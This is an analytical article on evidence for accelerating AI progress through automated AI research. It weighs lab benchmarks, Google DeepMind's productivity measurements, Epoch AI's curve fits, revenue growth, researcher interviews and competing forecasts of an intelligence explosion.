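These figures all measure how much faster people work with today's models. A one-time speedup can't remove a plateau, so it matters more whether each new model speeds up research further. The code figures Kwa quotes are an early sign of this. They rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. But three quarters at one company are too few to show a lasting trend, and the last increase was proportionally smaller than the one before.

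Some of Anthropic's tests are better evidence of ability. The company asks each new Claude model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The task stayed the same, so the results are evidence that successive models have become better at one part of AI development, one with a clear score and quick feedback. The improvement has not levelled off so far.

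In a more open-ended project, Anthropic's agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

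Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked models what they would have done next. A judging model rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's suggestion above it in 64%. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, the scores don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The increase between models is more informative, but with only 129 cases, several points of that increase could be due to chance.

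### Google's steadier picture

Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had measured its overall rate of progress and found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and greater investment.

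This is consistent with Anthropic's account. Engineers can produce far more code while overall progress speeds up only a little, and Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress.

We would also see a steady rise if AI was adding to the research effort while each improvement took more work, as happened with Moore's law. Or AI may have added little effective research so far, because people still had to take part in most changes. The reported figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Google would also have to publish how much its total research effort had grown, so that others could calculate whether progress per unit of effort was falling.

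The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident in an interview a few weeks later, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*The News International*, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). AI may have become much more useful in the meantime, or Kavukcuoglu may have been counting kinds of help that had not yet affected the index. Until the company publishes newer measurements, the October report is the better evidence about the pace of progress.

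### Rival explanations of the acceleration

Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures, but the shape of the data gives only weak support for the idea that self-improvement is already under way. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and checked how well each predicted later results. Across the three measures where progress sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a higher, steeper one for reasoning models.

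A new training method could easily produce that pattern by raising both performance and the rate of progress once. Feedback, in which better AI speeds up AI research, should make the line keep bending upwards. But Epoch found that several curves of that kind predicted nearly as well, so the data don't rule feedback out.

The speed-up may also be mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can reward a model for getting them right.

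Mythos Preview provided a more specific case to argue about. On Anthropic's own index, it represented about six months of normal progress in two. On Epoch's index, outside estimates put it close to the existing trend. Todd considers four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after falling behind.
- Anthropic had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep doing.
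- The model had learned general skills for working independently, which would help with tasks of any length.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast.

Todd thinks the first two are the most plausible. The last one doesn't fit the productivity figures, since a threefold speed-up is more than even Anthropic's staff survey would imply. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger and is some evidence for the compute explanation. Kaplan's later statement about Anthropic's training compute allows for such an exception.

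Todd also looks at revenue, which is harder to distort than a test score. The combined revenue of the leading companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, because the faster company makes up more of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown at roughly those two rates. Progress on a graph of the best AI models can speed up in a similar way when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

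### What researchers expect next

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven brought up limited computing power and five brought up data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

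Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. There are reasons to discount both groups. Some participants said that companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do and tend to attract people who believe in rapid progress. Others said that academics earn respect by being sceptical and risk looking like cranks if they discuss an intelligence explosion. The interviewers had invited 182 people, and the sample wasn't random.

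The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so the participants had not seen later progress. One of them suggested watching for a model that could manage 40-hour tasks, perhaps five doublings away. By the following spring, METR had found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's test could measure and three or four doublings from a starting point of one to two hours.

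In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a widely followed podcast, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

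That progress is strong evidence that AI can have original ideas, though many of the interviewed researchers had expected a lack of them to hold AI back. How far it applies to AI development depends on how easily a computer can check the work. A program can verify a mathematical proof in minutes or hours, while testing a new training method may require an expensive run lasting months. Many smaller problems in AI research, such as making code run faster, do have quick tests, and AI systems have improved most on those. In a survey of 45 self-improving systems, Tan and colleagues found that 69% worked towards a target that a machine could check.

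The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on 27 November 2026, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. On the same podcast in April 2025, Erdil had argued that research needs both ideas and computing power for experiments, and that AI still lacked several abilities, each of which might require a large increase in computing power.

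The two forecasts are closer than they first appear. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is substantial, and AI could match the best AI researchers long before it could do every job. The forecasts differ mainly over how much experiments and missing abilities will slow AI progress. Neither depends on a permanent plateau. The obstacles Erdil describes would slow progress, but AI could still overcome them with enough time and computing power.
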